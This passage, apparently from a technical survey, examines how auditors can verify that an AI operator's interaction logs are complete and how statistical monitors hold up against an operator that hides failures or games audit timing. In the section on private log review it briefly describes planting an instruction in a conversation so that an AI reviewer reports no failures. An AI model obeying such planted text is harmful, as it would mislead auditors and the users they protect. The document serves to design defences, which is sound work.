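For a 95% chance of catching the operator that hides 90 failures, about 3.3% of users would have to verify. The formula also assumes that each hidden failure belongs to a different user. If all 90 came from three users and 5% of users verified, the operator's chance of escaping detection would be 0.95^3, or 0.86, instead of 0.01.

Cryptocurrency exchanges already use a similar check to prove how much they owe, by letting customers confirm that the published total includes their balance. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) assumes that between 0.01% and 0.1% of customers verify when they have to run cryptographic software, and between 0.5% and 5% when they only have to find their entries in a public table. These rates were not measured, but if they are roughly right, a check that requires any technical effort would probably miss 90 omissions.

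The formula fails if the operator can guess who verifies. Suppose 5% of all users verify, but the operator omits only failures from users whose chance of verifying is 0.1%. The chance that all 90 omissions go undetected rises from 0.01 to 0.91. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) criticises an earlier argument that an exchange is safe even if only 0.05% of its customers verify, because the argument relies on customers verifying independently and at random.

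They also describe a customer who agrees not to verify her balance. The exchange records it as zero to hide its debts and promises to pay her first. She takes no risk, because she can still complain later and say she forgot to check. An AI operator can do this more easily when the failures come from its own internal use. Its staff may hold valid receipts, but they have little reason to expose their employer, so r is close to zero.

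Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balance. Auditors can then check that the exchange changed no balance without permission, even if most customers never look. In their tests, the system handled up to ten times as many updates as earlier systems. If chatbot users also signed their requests, an operator couldn't invent or rewrite them. It could still drop a new request, since no earlier entry in the log would reveal the omission. Mohamed and Karame's customers have the same problem, so they must check once after each update that the exchange has applied it.

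The checks should run in independent apps or in business customers' own systems, because an app from the operator could report success every time. A receipt covers only what reached the user, so if an agent deletes a file and doesn't mention it, the user can't tell if the deletion is missing from the log.

### Public logs with outside witnesses

A receipt check can't establish that the log is complete if the operator can show users a root that includes their conversations and give the auditor another that leaves out the failures. Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting fraudulent website certificates, deals with a similar problem. *VCT* (2026) explains that the system keeps certificates in public logs that operators may only add to, and that outsiders check each new root for consistency with earlier ones.

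The check uses the structure of the Merkle tree. Suppose a log has four records and the root R4. After four more records arrive, the operator hashes them into a single value, Q, and the new root is

R8 = Hash(R4 || Q).

A witness that stored R4 asks for Q, recomputes R8 and checks whether it matches the published root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four records, the two roots would not match. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the witness never has to read the records. It only has to store and sign one short root for each update.

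The guarantee in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) holds only if someone preserves the roots and exports them from the system. The servers that register commitments for the random draw could also do this. Their rule against registering the same log twice would also rule out a second root, if users and the auditor require every server's signature.

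Conversations are harder to record in such a log than certificates because they are private and users legitimately edit old prompts or regenerate answers. *VCT* therefore avoids a single global log and checks whether its rules permit each change to a conversation. For an audit, the operator could instead add every edit and regenerated answer as a new record. It could also honour deletion requests by destroying the text and the secret random number while keeping the hash.

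The auditor would then know how many records the operator had deleted. If 2% of a million records were deleted before the draw, the upper bound on failures would be more than 20,000, because all 20,000 deleted records might have been failures. Drawing the sample within seconds of each commitment would avoid most of this uncertainty. These measures would not account for interactions that were never logged.

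### Recording traffic on the network

The auditor could record the traffic independently. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes this for treaties between rival countries. Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the draft, and nobody has built the complete system.

A device called a network tap would sit on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. It would copy the passing data, hash it in small batches and send only the hashes to the auditor. The operator would receive the same hashes and recompute them to check that the tap was leaking nothing else. The operator would also keep the original data and a list showing which hashes belong to which interaction.

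Later, the auditor would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching data to a sealed computing environment inside its data centre. Computers there would check the data against the hashes and rerun the model to see whether it produces the recorded answer. The operator would fail the check if it had lost the data or if the data didn't match.

An auditor could draw the random sample from this traffic instead of from the operator's records, then look for each selected interaction in the log. An operator that omitted 90 failures would have to explain why some of the traffic had no entry. Because a tap cuts data into arbitrary pieces, the auditor would have to request stretches long enough to contain whole interactions.

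Computers from different suppliers would repeat each calculation and compare results, so neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other. They would still have to trust the physical security, which includes guards, cameras and inspections of the cables. Cankaya expects that, to be acceptable, such a system must meet a target cost of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic as the design requires.

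An operator might try to bypass the taps with signals sent by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more practical to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, an operator could still secretly send about 5,400 answers a day, each 2,000 characters long. A company hiding a chatbot's mistakes would have little reason to do this when it could send the traffic to rented servers in another building, where the taps would miss it if the auditor didn't know about those servers.

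### Chips that sign and number every record

Secure hardware is a less intrusive alternative. The operator would run its service inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the processor that holds a signing key the operator can't extract. The chip can prove to outsiders which program is running. That program would number each interaction, sign the record before the operator could alter it, and add one to a counter that never goes backwards. If record 417 later disappeared, the auditor would see a gap in the numbering. The auditor would also get the current count from the enclave, since otherwise the operator could drop the latest records without leaving a gap.

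Signing takes little computing time, but the operator would have to run every server this way, because an interaction that bypasses the enclave gets no number. In a simulation by Theodoro, 5% of an agent's actions bypassed the gateway that assigned numbers, and a 95% interval based on the counter contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials. When the logs instead lost numbered records one at a time, the interval contained the true total in 94% of trials.

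The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya rejects relying on that trust between rival governments, citing researchers who hid a backdoor in a chip by changing only how its silicon was treated, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A regulator checking a domestic chatbot company can more reasonably accept a commercial chip, since the company would need the manufacturer's help or an unknown flaw in the chip to forge the records.

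### Comparing the log with bills, tokens and energy

Other records may show that an interaction took place. Zhao recommends matching the log with an independent record in both directions. Checking that every entry in the independent record has a counterpart in the log tests for omissions, and the reverse check tests for invented interactions. In Zhao's example, a company claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March. The auditor compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's delivery record and with the approvals on a separate server. If the approval record is complete, one such email with no recorded approval contradicts the claim.

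Bills can serve a similar purpose for business customers who pay by the token. If customers' invoices add up to 500 million tokens and the log contains only 499.9 million, the log is incomplete. Matching totals are weaker evidence that it is complete, because an operator that removed 90 failures could add 90 invented interactions of the same length. The auditor should therefore match individual charges to log entries, preferably using the customers' own copies of the bills. People who use a free chatbot receive no bill, and internal use may not be billed either, so this check can miss both.

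Energy and computing time cover free and internal use, but far less precisely. If the auditor can predict the servers' electricity use to within 1%, up to about 10,000 missing interactions in a million could pass as measurement error. Comparing predicted and actual use could reveal a second service running on the same machines, but not 90 missing conversations. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory and computing capacity the recorded work should have used and comparing this with the machines' output.

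When no single record is complete, the overlap between several can show how much all of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log caught 80% of the actions in the first. If the two logs lose records independently, the second also caught about 80% of all actions, so the total is about

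900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000.

The logs contain 980 different actions between them, so about 20 are in neither.

Theodoro tested a version of this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs that failed integrity checks. If those 23 count as misses, the success rate falls to just under 90%, and the test no longer shows that the method met its 90% target.

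The estimate depended on a third record, which showed the effects of the agents' work, such as changed data and sent messages. With only the two ordinary logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, actions that the third record couldn't show were missing from the logs a fifth more often than other actions. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

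Capture-recapture is therefore better at estimating how many records were lost by accident than how many were hidden deliberately. If an operator deletes the same 90 failures from every log, they are also missing from the overlap between logs, so the estimate excludes them. To catch such an operator, the auditor needs at least one record that the operator can't edit.

### What election officials check before sampling

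Election audits have the same weakness. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) warns that a risk-limiting audit generally can't detect that the paper record is unreliable. Officials should first carry out a separate compliance audit of how the ballots were handled. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) write that a risk-limiting audit is "mere theater" unless there is strong evidence that the paper record is accurate enough.

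*SOBA* (2011) says the compliance audit should check whether anyone could have lost, added, altered or swapped ballots between the vote and the count. The audit should also check that the number of ballots printed equals the number that came back voted, unvoted or spoiled. If an election fails these checks, *SOBA* recommends declaring no outcome, but it notes that many states would still legally treat a hand count of compromised ballots as correct.

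Checks against independent records have revealed omissions. In Humboldt County, California, a transparency project rescanned the paper ballots from the November 2008 election and counted them with its own software. The project found that a defect in the official software had silently discarded the results of an entire batch.

An AI audit could borrow the accounting rule from elections and require the number of receipts issued to equal the number of readable records plus the number marked as deleted or lost. But election officials start with a known supply of paper and a list of registered voters, which limit how many ballots can exist. Chatbot use has no limit known in advance, so the auditor has to work one out from numbered receipts, network recordings or bills.

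With such a limit, the auditor can still draw conclusions from an incomplete list. Bañuelos and Stark consider a county that lists 22,371 ballots but may have received up to 24,000. They add 1,629 imaginary ballots to the list, and if the sample includes one, the auditors assume the worst about it. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this keeps the audit reliable.

When a log can be missing only a few interactions, adding the largest possible number missing to the usual bound on failures gives a tighter bound than including imaginary entries in the sample. Suppose the operator lists a million interactions, the auditor can show that at most 1,000,500 took place, and a sample of 10,000 finds no failures among the listed ones. If the auditor had added 500 imaginary entries before sampling, the sample would contain about five of them, and counting those as failures would give an upper bound of about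 1,050. Sampling only the listed interactions gives the usual bound of 300, and adding all 500 that could be missing raises it to 800.

### Reviewing logs without releasing them

A complete log must include conversations that users would rather delete and records that some customers' contracts forbid the operator to keep. An operator can therefore cite privacy to justify leaving interactions out. One proposal is to have an AI model read the logs in a sealed environment that releases only the model's conclusions.

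The operator and the auditor would agree on the model, its instructions and the exact form of the result. They would load this program into a secure enclave, and the chip would prove to both that nothing else was running there. The enclave would create an encryption key and keep the decryption key inside, so the operator could store the logs but not read them. After the random draw, the enclave would decrypt the selected interactions, the model would judge each one, and the enclave would release the number of failures.

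Cankaya proposes a version that doesn't depend on a single manufacturer. At least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would run the same review and release a result only if they agreed. Cankaya also cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which a model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

Short answers limit the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. An auditor who could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions could find out whether a particular person had discussed an illness. The agreed program should therefore fix the questions in advance and report only totals over many users.

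The reviewing model can also make mistakes, and someone might insert an instruction to report no failures into a conversation. An operator with its own copy of the model could test different instructions until one worked. To make this harder, the two sides could name several models and use the beacon to choose one once the operator could no longer change the log. The auditor could also mix in canaries to measure how many failures the model misses.

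Storing logs in encrypted form still means retaining them, and a flaw in the chip could expose them. For customers whose contracts forbid retention, the enclave could randomly decide whether to select each interaction as soon as it ended, review the selected ones immediately, and keep only the verdicts and hashes. The audit would then count failures in these customers' interactions without anyone storing the text. This would work only if the traffic reached the enclave before the operator could filter it.

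## Which error bounds survive an operator who reacts

An auditor with a complete log and a fairly drawn sample can still report a misleading error bound if the operator reacts to the audit. The operator may use a more careful model on days when it expects a check, replace the model after passing, or change its behaviour as it learns which interactions the auditor has picked. Some bounds hold against such an operator, but others assume that it never reacts.

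### Two sources of randomness

The rule of three comes from the binomial formula (1 − p)^n for the chance that n readings find no failures, where each reading has the same chance p of finding one. The randomness can come from the system or from the auditor.

An auditor who reads the first 10,000 interactions in March makes no random choice, so the formula holds only if the interactions are independent and identically distributed. An operator that knows the auditor's habit can use its best model for the first 10,000 interactions of every month. An auditor who waits until March's log is fixed and then draws 10,000 interactions at random doesn't need to assume anything about the system, because the draw supplies the randomness.

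The operator can't make its failures harder to catch by rearranging them in the log. If two of ten interactions are failures and the auditor draws three at random, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain neither failure, so the chance of a miss is 56/120, or 0.47. That count is the same wherever the operator puts the failures.

Wassily Hoeffding's error bound for independent draws applies unchanged to a sample drawn without replacement from a fixed log. The readings in such a sample are slightly dependent, since each draw changes what remains, but Hoeffding proved in 1963 that their totals are no more spread out than totals from independent draws. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) restates this result.

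### Known audit dates and replaced models

A random draw gives a valid bound only for the log it came from, so an operator can misbehave outside that log. Suppose an auditor announces which day of a 30-day month it will examine. The operator lets 1% of interactions fail on the other 29 days and none on that day. The auditor reads 10,000 interactions from the announced day, finds no failures and correctly reports a failure rate below 0.03% for that day. The rate for the whole month is about 0.97%, which is 32 times that bound. If the operator had to commit to the logs for all 30 days before a public random value selected interactions from the whole month, the sample could include failures from any day.

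No sample of the logs can protect users from a model that the operator installs after the audit. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a result stays accurate that long. Language models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

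A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used to reach it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. The successors of the retired models had the same preference to different degrees. Providers had promised zero to six months' notice of changes, and in both cases Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

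Facchini recommends that every answer identify the model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. If the operator's log labeled each answer with its model version, an auditor could tell which readings apply to the current version. But the operator writes the labels, so the auditor would need some proof that they are true.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) presents a theory of audits that anticipate updates, in which the auditor works out which future models would preserve the property under audit. The theory relies on the model's owner to supply independent random samples and tell the auditor about its planned update, but an operator trying to mislead the auditor would do neither.

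### Bursts of failures

Reading logs in whole blocks of time is convenient, because the auditor can follow events in order and the operator retrieves only a few files. But it works badly when failures come in bursts, for example after a faulty update that the operator reverses an hour later.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 hours with 1,000 interactions in each, and all 100 failures happen in one hour. If an auditor reads ten whole hours chosen at random, the probability of including that hour is 0.01. Reading 10,000 interactions drawn at random from the whole log instead raises the probability of finding at least one failure to 0.63.

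| How the auditor spends 10,000 readings | Detection if all 100 failures fall in one hour | Detection if 100 different hours have one failure each |
|---|---|---|
| Ten whole hours | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Random interactions from the whole log | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Ten random interactions from every hour | 0.65 | 0.63 |

All three designs find one failure on average. But if the auditor samples whole hours and the failures come in a single burst, the audit has a 1% chance of finding all 100 failures and a 99% chance of finding none. Drawing ten interactions from every hour works well in both cases, and it suits an operator that commits to its log hourly.

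An auditor who samples whole hours also can't validly apply the rule of three to individual interactions. Ten clean hours contain 10,000 interactions, but the auditor made only ten random choices. From those, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the hours contained a failure.

### A failure rate that changes during the audit

An operator can also vary its failure rate from hour to hour, and an audit that samples every hour can cope with this. Imagine that the auditor draws one interaction at random from each hour's log as soon as the operator commits to it. Let q_t be the chance that the review in hour t finds a failure, given that all earlier reviews were clean. The random draw makes this chance equal to the expected share of failures in that hour's log. The probability of n clean reviews is then

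(1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_n) ≤ (1 − q)^n,

where q is the average of the n chances. The inequality holds because a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal.

An operator with a given average failure rate is therefore most likely to escape detection if it keeps the rate constant. If the average is 0.1% over 3,000 hours, a constant rate gives a clean record with probability 0.0497. Concentrating the failures in 30 hours at a rate of 10% lowers that probability to 0.042. If the failures are concentrated in three hours in which every interaction fails, the auditor is certain to find one.

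After 3,000 clean hours, or about four months, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the average rate was below 0.1%. This holds even if the operator changed the rate every hour or reacted to each result. The bound doesn't cover hour 3,001, because q_3001 isn't in the product. The operator could let every interaction fail in that hour without making the earlier clean record less likely.

The average also gives every hour the same weight. Suppose half of a day's traffic arrives in one busy hour, when 1% of interactions fail, and nothing fails during the rest of the day. The average of the hourly failure rates is about 0.04%, but 0.5% of the day's interactions fail. An auditor who cares about the number of people affected should sample each hour in proportion to its traffic.

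### Looking at the results as they arrive

An auditor who reads interactions every day will want to look at the results before the planned end, and the usual bounds don't account for that. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and an auditor wants to certify that it is lower. The auditor could certify the system after finding no failures in 3,000 readings, at most one in 4,750, or at most two in 6,300. Each rule has a 5% risk of error when used alone, but an auditor who tries all three in order has a 9.4% chance of wrongly certifying the system.

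The risk keeps growing with more attempts. An auditor who reads until any 3,000 consecutive interactions are clean will certainly get such a run eventually, after about 19,000 readings on average. More generally, someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation and stops once it looks significant will reject a true hypothesis with probability one, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) state in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

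A betting test avoids this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure chance is at least 0.1% at every step. After each clean review, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1/0.999. A failure reduces it to zero. If the claim is true, the stake after the next review is on average

(1 − q_t) / 0.999

times its current value. This factor is at most 1 because q_t is at least 0.001, so the auditor can't expect to make money.

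The stake reaches 20 after 2,995 clean reviews, since 0.999^(−2995) is just above 20. If the claim were true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 would be at most 1/20. This is because the average final stake of an auditor who stops betting at 20 can't exceed 1, and it would if the chance of reaching 20 were higher than 1/20. Jean Ville published this inequality in 1939. It holds for every stopping time, so the auditor can check the stake after each review and stop for any reason, with an error risk below 5%.

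In this test, a single failure permanently reduces the auditor's stake to zero. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, well below the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing the test. Another version risks only about half the stake on each review, multiplying it by 1.0005 after a clean review and by about 0.5 after a failure. The auditor then needs about 6,000 clean reviews to reach 20, plus about 1,400 more for each failure. The same system would eventually pass this version, after about 7,000 reviews on average.

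If the auditor bets the same fraction of the stake every time, passing the test also limits the average failure chance over the reviews so far because, as before, uneven rates with the same average can't help the operator. If the operator can predict how the fraction varies, it can time its failures for the smallest bets. The auditor could then conclude only that the failure chance fell below 0.1% at some step, which is far less useful.

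### A running bound on the number of failures

A confidence sequence replaces the yes-or-no answer with an error bound that the auditor can update after every reading. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs them for a finished list, such as a committed log. It treats every item as fixed, so all the probability comes from the random order in which the auditor reads.

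The auditor begins by giving a weight, called a prior, to each possible number of failures in the log. After each reading, the auditor updates the weights using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A number k stays within the bound as long as

starting weight of k / current weight of k < 20.

For the true number of failures, this ratio behaves like the stake in a fair bet, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the auditor's starting weights were badly wrong. In one of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's examples, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and the sequence shows after 61 draws that most of the balls are green.

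Bad weights do make the bound looser. The table gives 95% upper bounds for the log of a million interactions when the auditor has found no failures so far. The third column uses a prior under which about one interaction in 10,000 is expected to fail, and the fourth gives equal weight to every number of failures from zero to a million.

| Clean readings so far | Ordinary bound, for one look only | Running bound, prior expecting rare failures | Running bound, equal weights |
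|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 370 | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 98 | 140 | 440 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 51 | 140 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a prior with equal weights for someone with no idea of the answer. That is reasonable for an election, where either candidate might have most of the votes, but it quadruples the bound in an audit for rare failures. With a sensible prior, letting the auditor check the results at any time raises the bound after 10,000 readings by only about a quarter. The auditor must choose the prior before reading anything.

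The log doesn't change between readings, so the auditor can also keep the tightest bound reached so far. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives another method, whose bounds are always tighter than those from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) extends the approach to amounts within a known range, such as the money an agent wrongly refunds.

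### An operator that watches the sample form

In a continuous audit, the operator learns which interactions the auditor has picked while still producing new ones. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied an adversary in this position. It sees whether the sampler kept each item before sending the next, and tries to make the sample as unrepresentative as possible.

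Their attack uses numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first sends 0.5, then sends 0.75 if the sampler keeps it or 0.25 if not. Each later number is above everything the sampler has kept and below everything it has passed over. The final sample therefore consists entirely of the smallest numbers in the stream, and its median is far from the true median even though every random choice was fair.

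Each step of the attack requires another binary digit, so fooling a sampler over a million items takes numbers a million digits long. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the attack theoretical for this reason. They also prove that a larger sample defeats any such adversary when the number of categories is limited. Suppose the auditor wants the sample to give the right share for each of R categories, to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A random sample of fixed size is large enough if it contains at least

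2 × (ln R + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

items. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 74,000 items for one category, 212,000 for 1,000 categories and 350,000 for a million.

An auditor who defines "failure" in advance and measures only its overall rate has just one category to estimate, and doesn't need a substantially larger sample even if the operator can see the sample. The attack distorts a category that the draws themselves determine, namely all the numbers below the final one. An auditor is more exposed to this when comparing failure rates across hundreds of topics, or when choosing a category after seeing the sample.

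The formula is of little use for rare failures, because a margin of one in 10,000 would require about 740 million readings. A simpler argument bounds the chance of missing every failure. If the auditor draws each interaction with probability 1% after the operator has recorded it, the operator can't predict whether a new failure will be drawn, even knowing all the earlier draws. The chance that the operator reaches 100 failures without the auditor drawing any is therefore at most 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

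Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, found exactly which families of categories a sample of fixed size can represent against an adversary that reacts. They replaced ln R with the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible predictor that knows only the family of categories. The required sample size is then proportional to

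(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is that dimension. Take a risk score with 1,000 possible values, and let the categories be "score at most 1", "score at most 2" and so on. Here d is nine, because an opponent can halve the remaining range about nine times. If the score can be any real number, the halving never ends, and no sample of fixed size is safe.

Alon and colleagues contrast this adversary with an oblivious one, which fixes the stream in advance and gets no feedback. Against an oblivious adversary, a smaller quantity, the VC dimension, replaces d. It is the largest number of items that the categories can divide in every possible way. For risk scores it is one, even if the score can be any real number. Hiding the sample from the operator makes the operator oblivious, so a much smaller sample can be enough.

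A public beacon lets the operator see which interactions have been selected as soon as its value appears. An auditor could hide the selection by adding its own secret number to each draw and revealing the secrets only at the end of the month. But the operator would then have to keep every interaction for the whole month, including those that users had asked it to delete. Hiding the selection therefore reduces users' privacy, and if the auditor is estimating only a single overall failure rate, the gain from secrecy is probably too small to justify the extra storage.

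### Monitoring a system that drifts

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that audits of deployed AI should use continuous statistical monitoring to check whether a system breaks set limits. Researchers have built several such monitors, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had applied anytime-valid methods, which let an auditor check the results at any moment, to assessing governance evidence. Most of these monitors assume that the environment changes by itself, so an auditor has to check whether each one still works when the operator deliberately changes the system.

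Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, make the fewest assumptions. Their monitor bets that the failure chance has risen above a limit ε, multiplying the stake after each review by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, based only on earlier results. If the failure chance never exceeds the limit, the risk of a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however conditions change and however each step depends on earlier ones. They tested the monitor on image recognition and on the wear of a ship's engine, among other tasks. In the image tests, simply tracking the average error caused too many false alarms, while the betting monitors kept them under control but reacted more slowly. The absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the system is safe. Timans and colleagues say that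 assurances about the future are possible only if conditions stay the same.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements expensive human reviews with machine reviews. At each step, an AI model judges a large batch of answers, and people judge a small one. The monitor corrects the failure rate found by the machine in the large batch by the average difference between human and machine verdicts in the small batch. The corrected rate is right on average even if the machine's verdicts are poor, but it is more precise when they are more accurate.

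In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error since the start exceeded the limit at step 280. With one human and 15 machine reviews per step, the monitor raised the alarm around step 500, compared with step 530 for human reviews alone. Their false-alarm guarantee, which they call assumption-free, allows any change between steps but requires the reviewed answers within each step to be independent draws from the same source. An auditor can satisfy this condition by drawing answers at random from each hour's committed log.

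A monitor that tracks the average failure rate since the start lets a patient operator cheat by building up a clean record first. After nine months without failures, an operator with steady traffic could let 1% of interactions fail for a full month before the average reached 0.1%. The monitor of Timans and colleagues tests the chance of failure at each step, so a clean record doesn't offset later failures in this way.

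Other monitors check for a change in the pattern of results. Many assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by reweighting the data, so that a harmless change in users, such as a younger group of patients, doesn't cause an alarm. On three datasets, its monitor detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average, while a test that tracked errors directly took 537 to 803.

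This speed requires stronger assumptions. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows each new observation to depend on which results came before it, but not on their order. An operator that becomes careful for a day after each failure the auditor finds would violate this condition. A monitor that looks only for change would also miss a failure rate that was too high from the first day and stayed at that level.

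An AI system that keeps learning in use can cause a similar problem without any intent to deceive. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) explains that such a system's errors can be related over time, and that its own adaptation can strengthen the relationship. The scores the monitor receives are then no longer exchangeable.

Zhou and colleagues study an auditor who searches for weak spots, choosing each test based on the last result. The auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a minimum standard for every sizeable group of queries. If the standard is 90% correct answers and the auditor bets on 70%, each wrong answer triples the stake and each right one reduces it by about a fifth. Three wrong answers in a row multiply the stake by 27, which is enough to reject the claim. Some of their tests needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion, but only because the failures they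 looked for were common. Such a search can't estimate average performance, and failing to find a weakness shows little unless the auditor's strategy would have found any that existed.

| Monitor | What raises the alarm | What the false-alarm guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | The failure chance exceeds a limit at some step | Bets use only earlier results, and each loss lies within a known range |
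| Zhang and colleagues | The average error since the start exceeds a baseline by too much | Independent draws within each step and in the baseline data |
| Prinster and colleagues | Results stop fitting the expected pattern | Correct weights, a stable link between inputs and right answers, and no effect from the order of past results |
| Zhou and colleagues | Some sizeable group of queries falls below a standard | The system responds to any given query with the same probabilities throughout |

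An operator could also exploit the time a monitor takes to react. Consider a monitor with a failure-rate limit of 0.1% that multiplies its stake by ten after each failure and shrinks it by 0.9% after each clean review. If the failure rate is 1% from the start, the stake reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after fewer than 300 reviews on average. If 1,000 clean reviews come first, the stake has shrunk to about 0.0001 when the failures begin, and the alarm takes more than 900 further reviews. Timans and colleagues let their monitor adjust its bets, but they still expect it to detect later changes more slowly.

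Prinster and colleagues shorten the delay with an older technique, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts a new bet at every step and adds up all the stakes. A recent bet hasn't had time to shrink, so a long clean history no longer protects the operator. The drawback is that the procedure will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system never breaks the limit. In their experiments, they set the threshold so that false alarms would come at least 20,000 observations apart on average. An auditor who reviews 100 interactions a day would then average at most one false alarm about every six and a half months.

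## How much auditing deters cheating

An auditor who reads 1% of a log has only a 1% chance of finding a single hidden failure. People who want an audit to find failures would call that useless, but others think an audit succeeds if it makes cheating not worth the risk, and a small chance of detection can do that when the penalty is large. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment.

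### When honesty pays better

Let p be the chance that the audit exposes a cheating operator, G the operator's gain if it escapes, and R its loss if it doesn't. On average, cheating earns

(1 − p)G − pR.

An honest operator earns zero, so cheating doesn't pay if this amount is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition

p ≥ G / (G + R).

Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if a random sample has a 10% chance of detecting cheating, the loss must be at least nine times the gain. With a 5% chance, it must be at least 19 times the gain. Secretly redrawing the sample lowers the chance of detection. Five hidden draws cut a 10% chance to one in 100,000, so the loss would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

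R can include more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models operators that must remove people's data from trained models. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and also has to remove the data properly, which makes its model less useful.

The condition assumes that an exposed operator loses what it gained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the rule that a company complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection times the total loss. Under that rule, the company keeps its savings even when the auditor catches it. The penalties needed under the two rules differ little when the operator hides one failure, but greatly when it hides many. For a 1% random sample, the table gives the smallest penalty that deters the operator under each rule, as a multiple of its gain from each hidden failure.

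| Hidden failures | Chance of detection | Penalty if the operator forfeits its gains | Penalty if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 95 | 105 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 58 | 158 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | below 1 | 1,000 |

A regulator that confiscates the gains can therefore set one fixed penalty, and a penalty that deters an operator from hiding one failure will also deter it from hiding a thousand. Without confiscation, the penalty has to grow with the number of hidden failures.

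Raising the penalty looks cheaper than reading more records, but audits sometimes accuse honest operators. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies people who game automated screening, makes false accusations part of the choice between more detection and heavier penalties. If an honest operator fails the audit with probability f, honesty also has an expected cost of fR, and the loss must be at least

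(1 − p) / (p − f)

times the gain. With p at 10% and f at 5%, that is 18 times instead of nine. If honest and dishonest operators fail equally often, no penalty deters anyone.

### An adversary that fears exposure

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, use the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats only when it is unlikely to get caught. Cryptographers had mostly designed earlier protocols for either a party that follows the rules while trying to learn other people's secrets, or one that will do anything. Protecting against the second kind takes far more computing. Aumann and Lindell argue that many companies and governments fall between the two, because they would cheat but couldn't tolerate the embarrassment of exposure.

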